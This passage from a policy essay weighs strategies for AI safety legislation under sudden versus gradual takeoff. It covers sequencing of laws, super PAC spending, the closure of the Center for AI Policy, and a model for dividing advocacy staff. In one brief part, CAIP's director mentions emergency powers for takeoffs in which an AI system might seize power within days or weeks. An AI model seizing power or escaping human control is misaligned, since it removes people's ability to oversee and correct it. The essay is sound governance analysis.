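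*How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues for similar caution but is more sceptical of regulation. Its author opposed SB 1047 because he wasn't confident enough about when the risks would come or what they would look like. He said he would change his mind if models learned to reason in steps and catch their own mistakes. OpenAI's o1 model then did so, and he supported SB 53 a year later. He thinks early rules are hard to undo, and points out that SB 1047's computing thresholds were out of date before Newsom vetoed it. He also defends "no regrets" policies against the criticism that they avoid hard trade-offs.

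It would be good for advocates, too, to name the evidence that would change their minds, as he did. But waiting for that evidence works less well for timing legislation. He took a few weeks after o1 appeared to decide that his condition had been met, while Congress might need four years to act.

Passing a transparency law first and binding rules second also takes time, even in a gradual takeoff. Suppose a ten-year takeoff begins when advocates start work on the transparency law, and they start campaigning for binding rules only once that law is in force. If each law takes four years, the binding rules arrive in year eight. At California's pace of about two years a law, they arrive in year four. In a six-month takeoff, binding rules help only if they are in force before it starts. On Greenblatt's figures, the chance that AI research will be fully automated within the next four years is between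 25% and 50%.

Amodei partly concedes the point. He worries that governments' current actions are at least a year behind AI's progress. A commenter on the Hyperdimensional essay added that waiting may show which policies are wise, but they may be harder to pass by then because more companies and politicians will have something to lose.

Events since 2025 also give limited support to the idea that transparency laws supply the evidence for stronger ones. Amodei credits the change in mood mainly to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, and SB 53 played no part in making the Hugging Face breach public. The important warnings have so far come from sources other than these laws, though the laws may still prove useful.

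Passing both steps at once could keep the benefits of sequencing without the second delay. A law could require disclosure immediately and impose binding duties automatically when a model crosses a stated threshold, such as doubling the speed of its developer's research. Legislators would argue about the threshold now instead of during a takeoff. They might choose badly, as they did with computing power in SB 1047, so an agency should be able to raise or lower it. If legislators refuse even a conditional duty, advocates can fall back on a draft held in reserve.

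### What evidence would settle the disagreements

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much a good future matters compared with mere survival, but much of it is about facts.

| Question | What a "yes" would favour | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does automating AI research greatly speed up progress? | Measures for a sudden takeoff | Companies' records of how much research they delegate, how often people step in, and how far internal models are ahead of released ones |
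| Will clear warnings come early enough to pass a law? | Sequencing | The time between a company's first internal sign of trouble, public disclosure and a vote |
| Can defenders keep up with attackers? | Resilience | How quickly defenders patch flaws that AI finds, and trials of whether current models help novices with laboratory work |
| Do weak laws lead to stronger ones? | Sequencing and low-regret measures | What states do in the years after passing a transparency law |
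| Does a larger American lead make a deal with China more likely? | Export controls | Both governments' behaviour in talks, and trends in smuggling and Chinese chip production |

The first question matters most and is the furthest from an answer. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models exceed the earlier trend in capabilities, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August, according to IFP. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast automated research. The paper notes that the available information comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, and that recent transparency laws don't focus on it.

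Better measurements will do little to settle the argument if people can explain away any result afterwards. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to prevent this with a pilot survey, which asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) how much acceleration they would expect given each of several hypothetical test results. Eighteen people are too few to establish what experts in general believe. But advocates could use the same method by writing down now which results would make them move staff from work on liability to work on emergency powers, or the reverse.

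Fist and colleagues want companies to publish measures of automation voluntarily, and recommend against legally requiring disclosure of most of them. In a gradual takeoff, voluntary publication might be enough, because researchers could compare companies over several years and press those that published little to publish more. In a sudden takeoff, a company could stop publishing just as its figures began to rise. Requiring companies to report those few figures confidentially to the government would protect trade secrets and still give officials a warning.

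## Dividing a limited advocacy budget: a worked example

Advocates must assign their staff before they have better evidence about takeoff speed. The example below divides ten staff-years (one is a year of full-time work by one person) between policy asks suited to a sudden takeoff and those suited to a gradual one. The inputs are invented, but the budgets and staffing of real groups help show how far to trust the answer.

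### How much capacity there is

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the field of AI safety governance at about 500 people in roughly 45 organisations worldwide. Only about a fifth of them do advocacy, which would make about 100 advocates.

Much more money goes into American elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on federal races. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported in September that Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, had raised $125 million. Public First Action, which supports stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta planned to put another $65 million into two committees for state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times'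 *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost.

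These results suggest that advocates don't need to match their opponents' spending. But that spending may still make legislators avoid a bill for fear of attack ads, an effect that election results can't measure. Leading the Future also had just over $20 million left after the election.

Donors often decide what their money can pay for. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Amodei has also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's testing proposal and its policies on job losses. Advocates for a liability bill or an emergency power can't assume that any of this money is available to them.

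### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is an example of a small group with a broad ask. It launched in June 2023 with four volunteers and tried to persuade Congress to pass binding safety laws.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) proposed a model bill that combined licensing, liability, emergency powers, monitoring of AI hardware and a new government office (*Model Legislation*, 2024). When CAIP released it in April 2024, it had no sponsors in Congress, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). That July, CAIP added narrower requests on cybersecurity, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers (*CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*, 2024). In April 2025, it revised the model bill to rely more on private auditors, partly to appeal to Republicans.

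In May 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, explained that the emergency powers were for takeoffs in which an AI system or a reckless developer needed a few days or weeks to seize power. He said that Congress would have time to pass ordinary laws if people lost control to AI gradually, and that some intelligence explosions would be too fast for any government to affect. This is a narrower argument for emergency powers than many advocates make, and it fits the timing test well.

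By then CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices had accepted its changes to their own AI bills, though none of those bills passed. CAIP had endorsed about a dozen other bills, and was the only listed supporter of one that would have spent $5 million to help laboratories check who was buying synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe listed these results while asking for donations, so he had reason to present them favourably, but he didn't claim that CAIP had changed any law.

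The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed because it ran out of money. It needed about $1.6 million a year for ten staff, but its funding had fallen by more than half and it had only about $150,000 left. Some funders told Green-Lowe that they had more promising options or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. CAIP had also made mistakes, especially by hiring too quickly and putting some people in roles that didn't suit them. It then announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was winding down.

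CAIP's closure is weak evidence on whether its ask was too broad, because none of the reasons Green-Lowe reports from funders concerned the bill's contents. The timing of the closure is more instructive. Green-Lowe expected Congress to act either after years of grassroots organising or after a disaster, and he wanted a bill and a network of contacts ready for that moment. The Hugging Face breach came more than a year after CAIP ran short of money. Other advocates could still use its draft, but the staff who knew the bill and had met with congressional offices were no longer there to promote it.

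### Why staff can't simply switch

A tort lawyer can draft a strict-liability rule and predict how judges would apply it, but she probably can't write a cybersecurity standard that engineers would accept. A standards engineer can, but may never have planned how to keep a hospital working while officials shut down the AI model it depends on, which is a crisis planner's job. A group that moves two staff-years from liability to emergency powers may therefore have to replace two people.

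Replacing them takes time. Green-Lowe estimated that finding and recruiting one employee took about 80 hours of work, and CAIP needed 19 months to reach its full team of ten. A six-month takeoff would leave almost no time to build a new team.

Most of the ten also had to support one another. CAIP had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe said the lobbyists needed support from policy experts, organisers and a communications director. When CAIP tried to do without some of these roles, congressional offices asked whom it represented or whom it had consulted, and the group lost credibility if it couldn't answer. A ten-person group that puts half its effort into liability might therefore get one tort lawyer and half of everyone else's time, rather than five tort lawyers.

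Legislators' attention is harder to expand than a budget. CAIP's usual meeting lasted 30 minutes, so presenting all five parts of its 2024 bill would have left six minutes for each. Green-Lowe said the group met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. At that rate, 406 meetings in just under two years would cover 50 to 60 people.

These limits are a reason to share meetings, with one lobbyist presenting a short list that several specialists have agreed on. They are also a reason to drop the weakest items, since a third request takes time from the first two even if it cost nothing to prepare.

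### Research or advocacy?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, written by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that the field should move effort from research to advocacy. It estimates that the US has about 3.6 AI safety researchers for every advocate. It says experts already know many useful precautions, but most policymakers don't believe the danger is real enough to justify requiring them. For instance, governments still generally don't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, although experts have recommended this for years.

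The post estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. About 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but the post counts only about three who push for safety even when it does them some political harm. In 2023, industry attended 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI, while civil society attended 12.

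One meeting rarely changes someone's mind. The post cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, a relatively effective method of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If policymakers respond similarly, advocates need to meet with them several times, and independent groups should make the same request. Funders may therefore need to support a second group even when the first already covers the subject.

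There are two reasons to discount the argument. The author's organisation would benefit from more advocacy funding, as the post admits. Careless advocacy can also turn one party against an issue or lock in a bad law, while weak research usually only wastes money. The author replies that AI policy is already partisan and badly regulated, but both problems could get worse.

The best way for a group to divide ten staff-years between research and advocacy also depends on the ask. Congress could require DNA screening or protect more whistleblowers without much further research, so those campaigns mostly need advocates. Licensing and international agreements still need better tests and verification methods, which more votes wouldn't provide.

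### Dividing ten staff-years

At CAIP's 2025 costs, ten staff-years would come to about $1.6 million. CAIP averaged about six full-time staff over just under two years, so ten staff-years is only slightly less than all the work it ever did.

The calculation uses four invented inputs:

- *P*, the probability of a sudden takeoff, is 0.3.
- *W*, the value of success in a sudden takeoff, is 3.
- *Q*, the probability of a gradual takeoff, is 0.7.
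- *V*, the value of success in a gradual takeoff, is 1.

Setting *W* at three times *V* reflects the view that preparation matters more when people have less time to correct mistakes. Someone who rejects that view can set both to 1.

The next assumption is that returns are *logarithmic*, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. Going from one staff-year to two then helps as much as going from four to eight. If *x* staff-years go to sudden-takeoff asks and the rest to gradual-takeoff asks, the expected benefit is:

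*PW* ln(*x*) + *QV* ln(10 − *x*)

A little more effort on sudden-takeoff asks adds benefit at a rate of *PW*/*x*. Taking that effort from gradual-takeoff asks loses benefit at a rate of *QV*/(10 − *x*). The best division is where the two rates are equal, because moving effort in either direction would then make things worse. Setting them equal gives the share for sudden-takeoff asks:

*PW* / (*PW* + *QV*)

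With the invented inputs, *PW* is 0.9 and *QV* is 0.7. The share is 0.9 divided by 1.6, or 56%, which is 5.6 staff-years.

But this treats both kinds of ask as equally likely to be ready in time. If sudden-takeoff asks are only half as likely to be ready, *PW* falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the share falls to 39%. A takeoff that starts soon could easily reduce their chances that much.

The answer is very different under *constant returns*, where the tenth staff-year does as much good as the first. Each staff-year is then worth 0.9 on sudden-takeoff asks and 0.7 on gradual-takeoff asks, so all ten should go to sudden-takeoff asks. Halving the chance of being ready lowers the 0.9 to 0.45, and all ten should then go to gradual-takeoff asks.

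| Invented case | Logarithmic returns: sudden / gradual | Constant returns: sudden / gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of ask equally likely to be ready | 5.6 / 4.4 staff-years | 10 / 0 staff-years |
| Sudden-takeoff asks half as likely to be ready | 3.9 / 6.1 staff-years | 0 / 10 staff-years |

The split also depends on the probability of a sudden takeoff. Under logarithmic returns, with equal readiness and the same values of success, a 10% chance gives sudden-takeoff asks 25% of the budget, while a 50% chance gives them 75%. Reasonable people's estimates differ by at least that much, so the formula can't settle their argument, but they can use it to identify which input they disagree about.

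### What a wrong split costs

Under logarithmic returns, moderate mistakes in dividing the budget lose little. Suppose sudden-takeoff asks are half as likely to be ready, but a group overlooks this and gives them 5.6 of its ten staff-years instead of 3.9. It achieves as much as a group that divides 9.4 staff-years perfectly, so it loses the equivalent of about 0.6 staff-years. If it gave sudden-takeoff asks nine staff-years, it would lose about 5.4. Avoiding an extreme split is therefore much more important than choosing between 40% and 55% for sudden-takeoff asks.

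Work on shared measures, which help in both takeoffs, further reduces the loss from a poor division. Suppose six of the ten staff-years go to a shared measure, such as better monitoring of models in internal use, and count fully towards both cases. Even the worst division of the other four would then lose only about one staff-year.

A shared measure can be worth choosing even if it is less effective in each case than a specialised one. With the original inputs, spending all ten staff-years on shared measures does more good than the best split between specialised ones if a shared staff-year does just over half as much good in each case as a specialised one.

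### A small group in a larger field

The formula suits a whole field better than one group, because the value of a group's work depends on what others are already doing. Suppose there are 100 other advocates, as the LessWrong post's figures suggest, and 80 of them work on sudden-takeoff asks for a year. The group's ten staff-years bring the total to 110. Under the first set of inputs, 56% of that total, or about 62 staff-years, should go to sudden-takeoff asks. The other advocates already contribute 80, so the group should put all ten of its staff-years into gradual-takeoff asks.

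If only 40 of the others worked on sudden-takeoff asks, the group should instead put all its staff on those asks. It should divide its staff only if between about 52 and 62 of the others worked on them. A small group should therefore usually specialise, even if the field as a whole should divide its effort almost evenly. Specialising also suits people who can't easily change jobs.

Groups can only do this well if they know what the others are working on. The count of roughly 100 advocates doesn't distinguish those working on emergency powers from those working on liability or standards. A yearly survey of how many staff-years each group spent on each kind of policy ask would cost little and could prevent several groups from filling the same gap.

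A logarithmic model may also overstate the value of very small efforts. It implies that the first staff-year on an ask is the most valuable, but meetings may achieve almost nothing until enough legislators have heard the same request from enough people. Suppose an ask needs four staff-years before anyone in Congress will sponsor it. A group that followed the 39% answer exactly would spend only 3.9 staff-years and might get nothing. It should either find the extra tenth of a staff-year or leave that ask to another group.
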